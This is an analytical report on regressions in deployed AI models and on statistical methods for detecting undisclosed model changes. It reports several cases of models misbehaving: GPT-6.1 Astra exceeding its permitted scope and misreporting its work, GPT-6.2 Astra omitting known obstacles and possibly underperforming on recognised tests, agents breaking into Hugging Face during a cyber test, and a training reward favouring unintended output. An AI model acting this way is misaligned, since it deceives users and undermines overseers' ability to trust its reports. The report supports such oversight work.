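GPT-6.1 Astra did improve on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI had been trying to fix. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training the model not to give up may have worsened the more dangerous fault of exceeding that scope, though OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause.

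The decision fits the 2025 rule well. Deception is one of the behaviours the rule names, and a model that ignores the limits of its task is unreliable. But in the remarks these reports quote, Jain refers to a bar for safety and alignment and doesn't mention the 2025 promise, and the reports don't connect the decision to it either.

OpenAI also had newer reasons to be strict. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then introduced tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model respects its limits and its users' intentions) that could block a model before OpenAI's own staff used it. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes these tests as part of the safeguards that model's hacking abilities required. The tests belong to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks such as cyberattacks, and have little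 to do with flattery. OpenAI might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even without its promise about personality and other behaviour.

The case also didn't test the hardest part of the 2025 rule, because OpenAI's own tests in September 2026 showed that the model had become worse. In April 2025 the numbers had looked good, though a few people felt uneasy. A company that stops a launch after bad test results may still go ahead when the only evidence against a popular model is that some testers dislike its manner.

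The timing invites some suspicion about OpenAI's motives, since cancelling a launch was a good way to look responsible. Earlier in September Sam Altman had joined calls for slower AI development, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to restrain the company. But OpenAI gave up its next flagship on the eve of its developer conference, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out that Anthropic released a new model the same day. A company interested only in appearances could have chosen something less damaging to its business.

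### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train it further by rewarding the behaviour it wanted. On 17 November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

GPT-6.2 Astra still had a version of one of the faults that had blocked its predecessor's launch. According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model and its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, a model asked to summarise ten files might summarise only nine and not mention that the tenth wouldn't open.

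This may well be less serious than what GPT-6.1 Astra did. Leaving out a problem can mislead a user as badly as a false claim, but OpenAI may have found that it happened rarely or in minor cases. The new model may also have been much better at staying within its scope, since it matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind of work. OpenAI disclosed the regression, which the "Blocker Deception" section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) presumably covers. GPT-6.1 Astra was too dishonest about its work to release, while the new model was not, though it was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect. Outsiders don't know how far apart the two were, because the news reports give no comparable figures for GPT-6.1 Astra.

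OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. thezvi suspects that it did worse on some tests of dangerous knowledge, deliberately or not, because it recognised them as tests. His evidence is indirect, but the concern applies to any rule that relies on testing before launch, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass the review and then misbehave with users.

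### Launches that stop in private

People heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI talked to a newspaper about it. Ordinarily, if a version of a model fails a test, OpenAI can train it further and release a better one a month later without telling anyone about the first. OpenAI describes its collection of system cards as showing how "deployed models" perform, so a model it never deploys has no obvious place there.

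OpenAI may have blocked many updates since May 2025 that would have made ChatGPT flatter users, or it may have blocked none. If it blocked none, every update may have been good enough, or OpenAI may have overruled its testers again. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so the absence of reports is not evidence that OpenAI has kept or broken its promise.

The public cases give a distorted picture. Outsiders use the released models, so they notice the faults that OpenAI's review misses, such as those in the o4-mini update of June 2025 and the flattering GPT-6 of October 2026. They don't see the faults that the review catches, which makes OpenAI look worse than it may be. But OpenAI can also choose which blocked launches to publicise, and it will naturally prefer those that make it look careful.

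OpenAI could correct much of this by publishing each year how many versions it had held back and for which kinds of behaviour. According to Engadget, Jain said the company would look for the root cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. If OpenAI also published those findings, along with the test scores, readers could compare the blocked model with the ones released before and after it.

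## Who noticed other regressions, and did published documents help?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of three more regressions that reached users. Server faults degraded some of Claude's answers in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins often in the months that followed, and Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026.

### Faults in the servers that run Claude

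In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent and persistent, and in late August Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three separate bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to these bugs alone. They were in the infrastructure (the servers, chips and supporting software that run the model), so Claude could get worse without any change to its weights or its prompt.

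The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads work among its servers and unintentionally misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

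The bug affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, presumably because a programming session involves so many requests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services were mostly unaffected. At the peak, 0.18% of requests through Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% of those through Google's were misrouted.

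Anthropic introduced the second bug on 25 August by misconfiguring servers that use TPUs, a type of chip made by Google. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that made no sense in context. For example, the answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug was harder to recognise. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one at random from the likely ones. Suppose Claude is answering the person with the café plan and has written "This is a". To use invented numbers, it might give "risky" a probability of 80% and "good" 10%. If the software drops the most probable token, "good" becomes the most likely choice, and the user gets a flattering answer even though the model is no more prone to flattery than before.

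Anthropic runs each model across several chips, whose results have to match on which tokens are most probable. Some calculations used more precise numbers than others, so the results could differ, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had noticed this under one setting in December 2024 and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it installed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens faster, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

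Anthropic reversed this change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It then saw user reports of problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and reversed the change there on 12 September. Users had noticed the decline first, and their reports also led Anthropic to a model it had overlooked.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its own checks did worse. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the bugs barely showed up in the company's evaluations. Privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the server change it had made that day.

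A published prompt wouldn't have helped users here. Release notes probably wouldn't have either, since companies have little reason to list a server change they consider routine. The useful document was a status page, where companies report outages. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company opened a public incident around the start of September and reported on the 12th that it had found the root causes. About a month after the first complaints, users at least had confirmation that they weren't imagining the decline. Anthropic finished fixing the routing on its own service by 16 September, six weeks after the bug appeared.

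Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, and may have begun doing so. It also stated that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders had no way to check this statement, and many stopped believing it the following spring.

### Three causes of unequal weight

Three changes described earlier caused the decline of Claude Code in 2026: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the prompt that limited the length of its replies. The lower default was probably the most important. It lasted 34 days, against 15 for the bug and 4 for the word limit, and most users kept it even after Anthropic added reminders that they could change it. The bug affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. The word limit can't explain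 complaints made before 16 April. Anthropic doesn't give the share of users affected by any of the three.

The bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner. Anthropic keeps recently processed text in a temporary cache so that Claude doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at every turn. Each time the bug deleted some reasoning, the cached text no longer matched the conversation, and Claude had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this caused the separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. On 23 April it reset the limits for all subscribers.

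Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because they weren't using quite the same product as the public. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested public versions. The faulty code had also passed several reviews by people and by software. Anthropic later had two of its own models review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6, one of the models the bug had affected, did not.

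All three changes were meant to make Claude process or write less text. This added to a suspicion among users that Anthropic was short of computing power and quietly rationing it. Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the faults had specific technical causes, and both can be true. Less text also means faster answers and slower use of people's allowances, which were Anthropic's stated reasons for the lower effort setting.

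Anthropic's repeated assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models is true here only in the narrow sense that the model itself did not change. Anthropic deliberately made medium effort the default after its own tests had shown that it gave slightly less intelligent results. A person who typed a request on 3 March and repeated it on 5 March could expect a somewhat worse answer the second time.

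### What users' logs showed

In early April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of her team's records on Claude Code's GitHub page. According to Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic*, it covered 6,852 sessions, with 234,760 tool uses and 17,871 reasoning blocks. Laurenzo concluded that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, saying that it changed code without rereading it and stopped before finishing. TechRadar reported that an automatic check for behaviour such as giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission had found nothing in early March but was then triggered about ten times a day.

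The analysis is limited to one team doing one demanding kind of work. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* noted that Claude also generated the report, so the evidence that Claude had become careless came partly from Claude. But anyone with the logs can recount how often Claude read a file before editing it. Few users had logs that went back far enough for the comparison, because Claude Code deletes them after a few weeks unless a user changes the setting.

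Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed part of it. Anthropic had recently begun to hide Claude's reasoning from the screen by default, because most people didn't look at it, and he suggested that the reasoning counted as missing was only hidden. This is a reasonable objection to a count of reasoning blocks, but it doesn't explain why Claude edited files without reading them.

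Judging by Laurenzo's logs, Claude's reasoning had also become about 67% shorter by late February. Cherny named two changes that could have contributed. One was the lower effort setting, which he dated to 3 March, too late to explain shorter reasoning in February. The other was *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides how long to reason. Anthropic had made it the default on 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6.

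Some hours later, Cherny read five session transcripts that another user had sent him. This user had been running Claude at high effort all along, so the new default wasn't the cause. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it made something up, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off. The user did so and still got poor results, but the bug that discarded earlier reasoning was probably still active at the time. Someone else reported a huge improvement.

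Anthropic had acknowledged one fault in a forum reply more than two weeks before it published its postmortem. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, and it dates the first of its three causes to 4 March, after the decline that Laurenzo found in her February logs. She may have been wrong about February, for the reason Cherny gave, or adaptive thinking may have been a fourth cause that Anthropic left out or considered too small to include. The postmortem may therefore be incomplete, although a company's own account is usually the best evidence about a regression.

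The users' evidence was confusing too. In the discussions around Cherny's replies, some developers complained that Claude had also got worse in tools made by other companies, although Anthropic says the API was unaffected, while others had noticed no change. Nolan cites the security firm TrustedSec, which told Forbes it had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, a much larger effect than anything Anthropic found. She also cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. But the much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so these tests show almost no decline. People who have heard that a chatbot is getting worse probably also start to blame ordinary mistakes on the decline.

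Some of them blamed the system prompt. One commenter shared a modified version of Claude Code's unpublished prompt, intended to stop Claude from preferring quick, simple fixes. He thought a prompt that favoured laziness "explains a lot". Anthropic later traced part of the decline to a line it added to the prompt on 16 April, after this discussion. As with Grok in July 2025, people looked for the cause in the text they could read, but the earlier faults Anthropic found were in a setting and in code that users couldn't see.

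### What Anthropic had announced

Anthropic notified users of the lower effort setting. Cherny said Claude Code showed them a message with a chance to opt out, and displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program afterwards. But one developer replied that he hadn't known about the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day's work. Users can easily dismiss a notice about faster answers when it appears in the middle of a task.

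According to Nolan, Anthropic executives also said that the company had announced two changes in its public changelog, one to make Claude faster and one in response to feedback about token use. Anthropic does use the changelog to announce settings that people can choose, such as a new effort level called "xhigh" and a slider for selecting it, which appear in an entry from April 2026. A company can also list a change there without knowing that it contains a bug. If users had read on 26 March that Claude would now clear old reasoning after an hour's break, someone who noticed Claude forgetting things after lunch could have made the connection.

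Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that users were accusing Anthropic of not being candid, and that the company had declined to answer specific questions on the record. By then Anthropic had restored the old effort setting and fixed the bug, and it had not yet added the word limit, so none of the three faults was in the current version. Anthropic did not give users a full account until its postmortem on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change. The software consultant Rajesh Jethwa pointed out this delay to LeadDev, but still considered publishing the postmortem a constructive step.

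Laurenzo had asked Anthropic to disclose whether it was capping Claude's reasoning and to show how many reasoning tokens each request used. This would be more useful than a postmortem, because a user whose requests fell from 20,000 tokens to 200 could see the change on the day it happened, whichever layer had caused it. She also asked for a subscription with longer reasoning. Anthropic promised none of this in its postmortem. It did promise broader tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt, gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less intelligent, and more staff on the public version. It also promised to explain product decisions on a new X account and on GitHub, which is the only one of its main promises that outsiders can directly observe.

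### Goblins

The third regression was much less harmful. In April 2026, people found an instruction to "never talk about goblins" in the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported that the prompt was in a file OpenAI had posted on GitHub with the tool's source code. The ban also covered gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures, unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. According to Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, the ban appeared twice in the file but was absent from the file's prompts for earlier models.

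The prompt twice told GPT-5.5 not to mention pigeons, so the model must have had a habit of mentioning such creatures, and OpenAI evidently hadn't managed to remove it by training. Comparison with the earlier prompts suggested that the habit was new or had become worse, but the file contained no clue to where it came from.

OpenAI answered that question on 29 April, within about a week of the model's release. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that it did so because enough people had started talking about the prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to November 2025, when the company released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher at the company had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both words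 to be included in the search. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the release and "gremlin" 52% more, but OpenAI didn't find this alarming.

In March 2026 both OpenAI and its users noticed a much bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI checked where they were appearing. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

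In its prompt for the Nerdy personality, OpenAI asked for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness, but the part it quotes doesn't mention creatures. OpenAI found that the main cause was a reward signal it had used in training to encourage the personality. It compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the signal tended to give the answers with those words a higher score. OpenAI hadn't intended this, but mentioning a goblin is presumably an easy way to sound playful.

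The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made this worse. The model wrote answers that mentioned goblins, some of those answers became examples for further training, and the model then mentioned goblins more often. When OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons on the list in Codex. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

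This explanation is well supported, though OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained without the faulty reward, which would test it most directly. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added the ban to the prompt as a patch.

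Outsiders could see the patch in the published prompt and infer the symptom from it, but not the cause. The prompt still helped, because it gave them something specific to ask about, and OpenAI answered in unusual detail. ChatGPT users had no published prompt to read, although goblins had been turning up in ChatGPT for about five months.

OpenAI doesn't say what share of users saw goblins mentioned in replies, and the mentions probably did little harm. The episode matters more for its similarity to the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025. In both cases OpenAI added a reward signal for a sensible purpose, and the signal also favoured something nobody had asked for. OpenAI took about four months to connect the goblins with the Nerdy personality, even though a computer can count them by searching for the word. Flattery is harder to trace because it has no single word to search for.

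### The incidents compared

The table lists the main incidents described so far. "Time" runs from the change to its repair or reversal, unless otherwise noted. The last column covers only what the company had published by the time the problem was under way. A postmortem helps with diagnosis almost by definition, so counting it would make every company look equally open.

| Incident | Layer that changed | Who noticed first | Time | Help from published documents |
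|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | System prompt | Users | Unknown | None published, but Grok recited its prompt, which allowed detection |
| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | Weights, perhaps also the prompt | A few testers, then users | 5 days | None |
| Grok brings up "white genocide", May 2025 | System prompt | Users | Hours | None, as xAI had not begun publishing |
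| o4-mini update raises content flags, June 2025 | Weights | OpenAI's monitoring | Under a week | None |
| Grok moves to the right, July 2025 | System prompt, probably with other causes | Users and journalists | Partly reversed after 2 days | Diagnosis, from the repository |
| Grok posts extremist messages, July 2025 | Code that assembles context, probably with other causes | Users | 16 hours | The repository misled diagnosis |
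| Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions, July 2025 | Weights | Users | About a week, to a provisional fix | The repository confirmed the repair |
| Claude's server faults, August–September 2025 | Infrastructure | Users | 6 weeks | Late detection, from the status page |
| ChatGPT reroutes sensitive messages, September 2025 | Routing | Users | Not reversed | Partial warning, from a blog post |
| OpenAI's models mention goblins, from November 2025 | Weights | Users and an OpenAI researcher | About 5 months, to an explanation | The Codex prompt showed the patch |
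| Grok undresses people in photographs, from December 2025 | Unclear | Users | No fix announced in the first week | Possible warning, from published safety instructions |
| GPT-5.2 gets less thinking time by mistake, January 2026 | Settings | Unknown | 25 days | None |
| Claude Code declines, March–April 2026 | Settings, code that assembles context, system prompt | Users | 47 days | Warning of the first cause only, from a notice in the product |
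| Fable 5 secretly weakens some answers, June 2026 | A safeguard | Readers of the system card | 2 days, to a decision to make it visible | Warning, from the system card |
| GPT-6 flatters users, October 2026 | Probably weights | Unknown | 3 weeks | None |

In nine of the fifteen incidents, users noticed the problem first, without help from any official document. They were quickest when the fault was obvious, as with Grok's posts, which anyone on X could read. They took longer to establish that Claude was making more mistakes than usual, because it had always made some.

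Published documents gave the clearest warning about the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, which Anthropic had included on purpose. Most of the other problems began with something the company had overlooked or thought harmless, so it had no reason to warn anyone.

Prompts also played a limited part in these failures. An edit to the system prompt was probably the main cause in three cases, all involving Grok, and one of several causes in the decline of Claude Code. Even a complete, up-to-date archive of prompts would not have explained most of the failures in the table.

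The table covers only a few cases, all of which became public, so the proportions don't show how regressions usually happen. Users no doubt noticed a smaller share of all regressions than the table suggests, since companies catch some faults themselves. The table also omits subtle changes that nobody noticed.

The table also leaves out complaints that no company ever confirmed. Some were probably wrong. But Claude's users also had a strong impression without confirmation for several weeks in 2025 and again in 2026, and they turned out to be right.

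## How can outsiders detect a change the company has not disclosed?

Most of the users who complained about Claude had only impressions, but outsiders can gather better evidence. They can check whether a chatbot is using its published prompt, and they can test whether its behaviour has changed, whatever the cause.

### Is the published prompt the one in use?

People usually check a published prompt by comparing it with text recovered from the live product. If different people recover the same several thousand words on different days, those words almost certainly come from a real text, because a model is very unlikely to make up the same passage each time.

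When outsiders extract a system prompt from a chatbot, differences from the published prompt are often more informative than matches. If several people recover the same unpublished line, the model can't have copied it from the published version. A match may only mean that the model found the published version, which is why Willison couldn't determine what Grok 4 Heavy's prompt was, even after someone got the model to produce text that began like one. Publishing a prompt therefore makes this check slightly less reliable.

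Even an exact copy of a system prompt shows only what was used in the chat it came from. Anthropic uses several versions of its core prompt and publishes one, so a prompt recovered from a chat can differ from the published one even when both are genuine.

A statistical test can check whether two chatbots use different system prompts without requiring either to recite its prompt. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) presents one for companies that suspect somebody of using their prompt without permission. The tester asks the suspect chatbot and a model running the known prompt the same questions, several times each. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the lists for each chatbot. The tester measures how similar the two averages are, then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question at random between the two groups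 and measures again. If the shuffled groups are almost never as different as the real ones, the prompts probably differ.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted this test to watch one chatbot over time. They had GPT-4o write five general questions for each topic and compared a model's answers before and after they changed its system prompt. In about a third of the trials, they left the prompt unchanged to measure false alarms. In some of the others, they instructed the model to believe in a conspiracy theory without saying so, but asked it only about politics in general. Across all trials, the test missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised false alarms on 5 of 196 unchanged ones.

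One experiment used the Grok 4 prompt that xAI had published. The test caught all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged trials. However, the experiment used only one altered prompt, which gave Grok a conservative Christian outlook, so all 37 detections were of the same large change. Thirteen unchanged trials are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. A test with a 20% false alarm rate would still raise none in 13 trials about once in 18 attempts.

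Kröger and Barkett ran both versions of Grok themselves, so their results are evidence about the method, not about xAI's honesty. A tester could check Anthropic's archive the same way by giving the published prompt to a Claude model on the API and comparing its answers with those of the same model in the Claude app. The test would probably find a difference even if the published prompt were accurate, because the app adds tool descriptions and other text. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can change the answers enough to detect.

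### Has anything changed?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) asks more generally whether two sets of answers come from the same model. Its method is meant to help people who rent open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from cloud companies. These companies can save money by storing the weights less precisely, and they may not tell customers. The tester has both the company's version and a copy of the original continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, ten times each. A program then compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If answers from one source match each other better than they match answers from the other, the two models differ.

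The *significance level* of a test is the rate of false alarms the tester accepts, and its *power* is the chance that it detects a real change. At a 5% significance level, this test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as less precise weights or a hidden watermark in the text. It also often detected extra training on computer code, although the passages were unrelated to code. This is encouraging for outsiders, who seldom know which subject a company has been working on.

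Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints* (addresses at which a provider offers a model) from nine providers in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, some of which differed from the original model as much as a different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and state that no provider saw the results before publication. Their code is public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

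Outsiders can check a closed model such as Claude by comparing its answers with its earlier ones, since they have no original to compare it with. This requires regular testing, which can get expensive. One independent project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a far cheaper method. Some providers return the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens along with the chosen token. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these probabilities. Further training or compression usually alters all of a model's weights, so even the probabilities for a reply to "x" shift slightly. They also fluctuate for harmless reasons, such as which other requests the server is handling, so the researchers compared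 averages over many replies.

Researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes, including one in Grok 4 on xAI's API. In the summer of 2025, they had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. The researchers therefore can't say how many of the 37 were real, or what changed in Grok 4.

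*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only the text of a model's replies. This makes it usable on endpoints that don't report word probabilities. Only 23% of those the group could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, did so. The method uses prompts for which two or more first words are tied as most likely. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but when words are tied, its first word varies. A tiny change in the model's weights can break the tie. The tester saves 50 replies to each of five such prompts and later sends each prompt three more times for comparison.

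The test uses three replies to each of five prompts because a single prompt could give a false alarm. If the model still picks between two tied words at random, all three replies to a prompt will be the same word a quarter of the time, which looks just like a broken tie. This would happen on all five prompts at once only about one time in a thousand. The researchers also required that a difference last at least four days. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company said it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

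*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for customers who use a model through a reseller, which might secretly substitute a cheaper one. The customer repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to pick different options, so 50 choices on each of five questions give a recognisable profile. The researchers tried all 240 pairings of a claimed model with a different actual one, among 16 current models, and the test nearly always distinguished the two.

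The table shows the size and accuracy of these tests. The score for the two from Chauvin's group is how often a changed model looks more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Study | What the tester compares | Answers per test | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whole passages, token by token | 250 | 5% false alarms by design; misses about 23% of changes | Under $1 per test |
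| Kröger and Barkett | Meaning of answers to five questions | Several per question | 5 false alarms in 196 trials; 10 misses in 454 | Not reported |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Probabilities of one token | 10 per version | 91.5% | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | First words on tied prompts | 15, against 250 saved | 90% | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Miao and colleagues | Choices from short lists | 250, against 5,000 saved | 5% false alarms by design; over 99.5% correct for four models | $0.003–0.048 per test |

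The researchers tried to detect different changes, so these figures don't rank their tests fairly. The test by Gao and colleagues scored only 67% on the 2025 benchmark from Chauvin's group, but that benchmark deliberately includes very small changes, some of which no user would ever notice.

A tester who gets an alarm from a test this sensitive can't tell whether the company has replaced the model or reworded its prompt, and the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the prompt is the same. Miao and colleagues also tried 26 configuration changes, including new system prompts, without changing the model. For GPT-6 Sol, their test always raised an alarm under the changes they classed as large. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it missed minor changes at least 69% of the time and never detected some of the large ones.

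### How many answers does it take to find a regression?

None of these tests shows whether a chatbot has become worse. To find that out, somebody has to decide what counts as a bad answer, such as simple praise for the café plan, and count how many each version gives.

Suppose the old version gives a bad answer 2% of the time and the new one 6%. Writing these rates as p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each version:

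n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. With these rates, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.076 ÷ 0.0016, or about 373 answers per version. One person with a script can collect that many in a day.

Rare faults are much harder to find. If bad answers rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, the rate triples as before, but the tester now needs about 7,800 answers per version. In both cases the tester can expect about 8 bad answers from the old version and 23 from the new one, but finding that many takes far more questions when the fault is rare. This matters most for dangerous mistakes, such as a wrong dose of children's medicine, which can be serious even at one answer in a thousand. Even for a more common fault, a tester who collects a hundred answers a week could reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the new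 rate were about 12%.

Grading errors make a change harder to detect. Few people want to read thousands of answers, so testers often use another model to grade them. If this grader wrongly marks 3% of good answers as bad, the tester needs about 660 answers per version to detect a rise in bad answers from 2% to 6%.

Frequent testing causes false alarms. A tester who checks every day at a 5% significance level will get about 18 a year from a chatbot that never changes. If the chatbot changes once a year, most first alarms will be false. A stricter threshold can keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at about 5%, but the tester would then need roughly 1,030 answers per version instead of 373. Repeating the test after an alarm takes fewer answers, and it works because a real change will usually show up again the next day and a chance result usually won't. Chauvin's group relied on the same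 idea when it waited four days.

Testers who watch many topics will face false alarms even if they don't test daily. With 20 topics and a 5% significance level, they should expect one false alarm per round. They should therefore decide beforehand which questions matter most and publish all their results, including those that show no change.

### What a published prompt adds

When a chatbot's answers change, its weights and its prompt may both have changed. Someone who has the old and new prompts can test the same model with each, using the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance, the change in prompt caused the difference.

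By early September 2025, The New York Times had published an analysis of Grok that used xAI's past system prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They did this through Grok's API with the system prompts xAI had used at various times, which in effect recreated older versions of the chatbot.

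By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government or the economy, according to results quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again. According to The Decoder, a business version without the public prompt gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the slant came from the prompt.

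The reporters' test is much better evidence than screenshots from X, because they chose the questions beforehand and used the same ones each time. It also shows that Grok did not move to the right on every topic. A user who asked only about taxes would have noticed a shift to the right, while one who asked only about abortion might have noticed a shift to the left.

But the reporters could recreate only what xAI had published. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's extremist posts were never in its repository, so the published July prompt did not include everything the bot received on 8 July. A sample of 41 questions is also small, and the result depends on which issues it includes.

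*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines cases in which models draw the wrong lesson from their training data, and repeats its tests on Claude with Anthropic's published system prompts added. The prompts made the failures much rarer and harder to reproduce, but did not eliminate them. Perhaps the detailed rules in the prompts directly counteract some of the failures. A tester who uses Claude's API without the prompt will probably overestimate how often the app fails in these ways.

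The same approach could measure the effect of individual edits. A researcher could remove the new "default stance" on refusals from the revised Opus 4.7 prompt of October 2026 and count how often the model refuses with and without it. Anthropic hasn't published such a measurement, but anyone with API access could make one while the model remains available.

### What the tests miss

Most of these methods work on the API, while most people use an app. API customers can often choose a fixed, dated version of a model, which the company is supposed to leave unchanged. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. That year, OpenAI repeatedly changed how ChatGPT behaved, including in its October update for people in distress. A tester who monitored only the API could have missed these changes.

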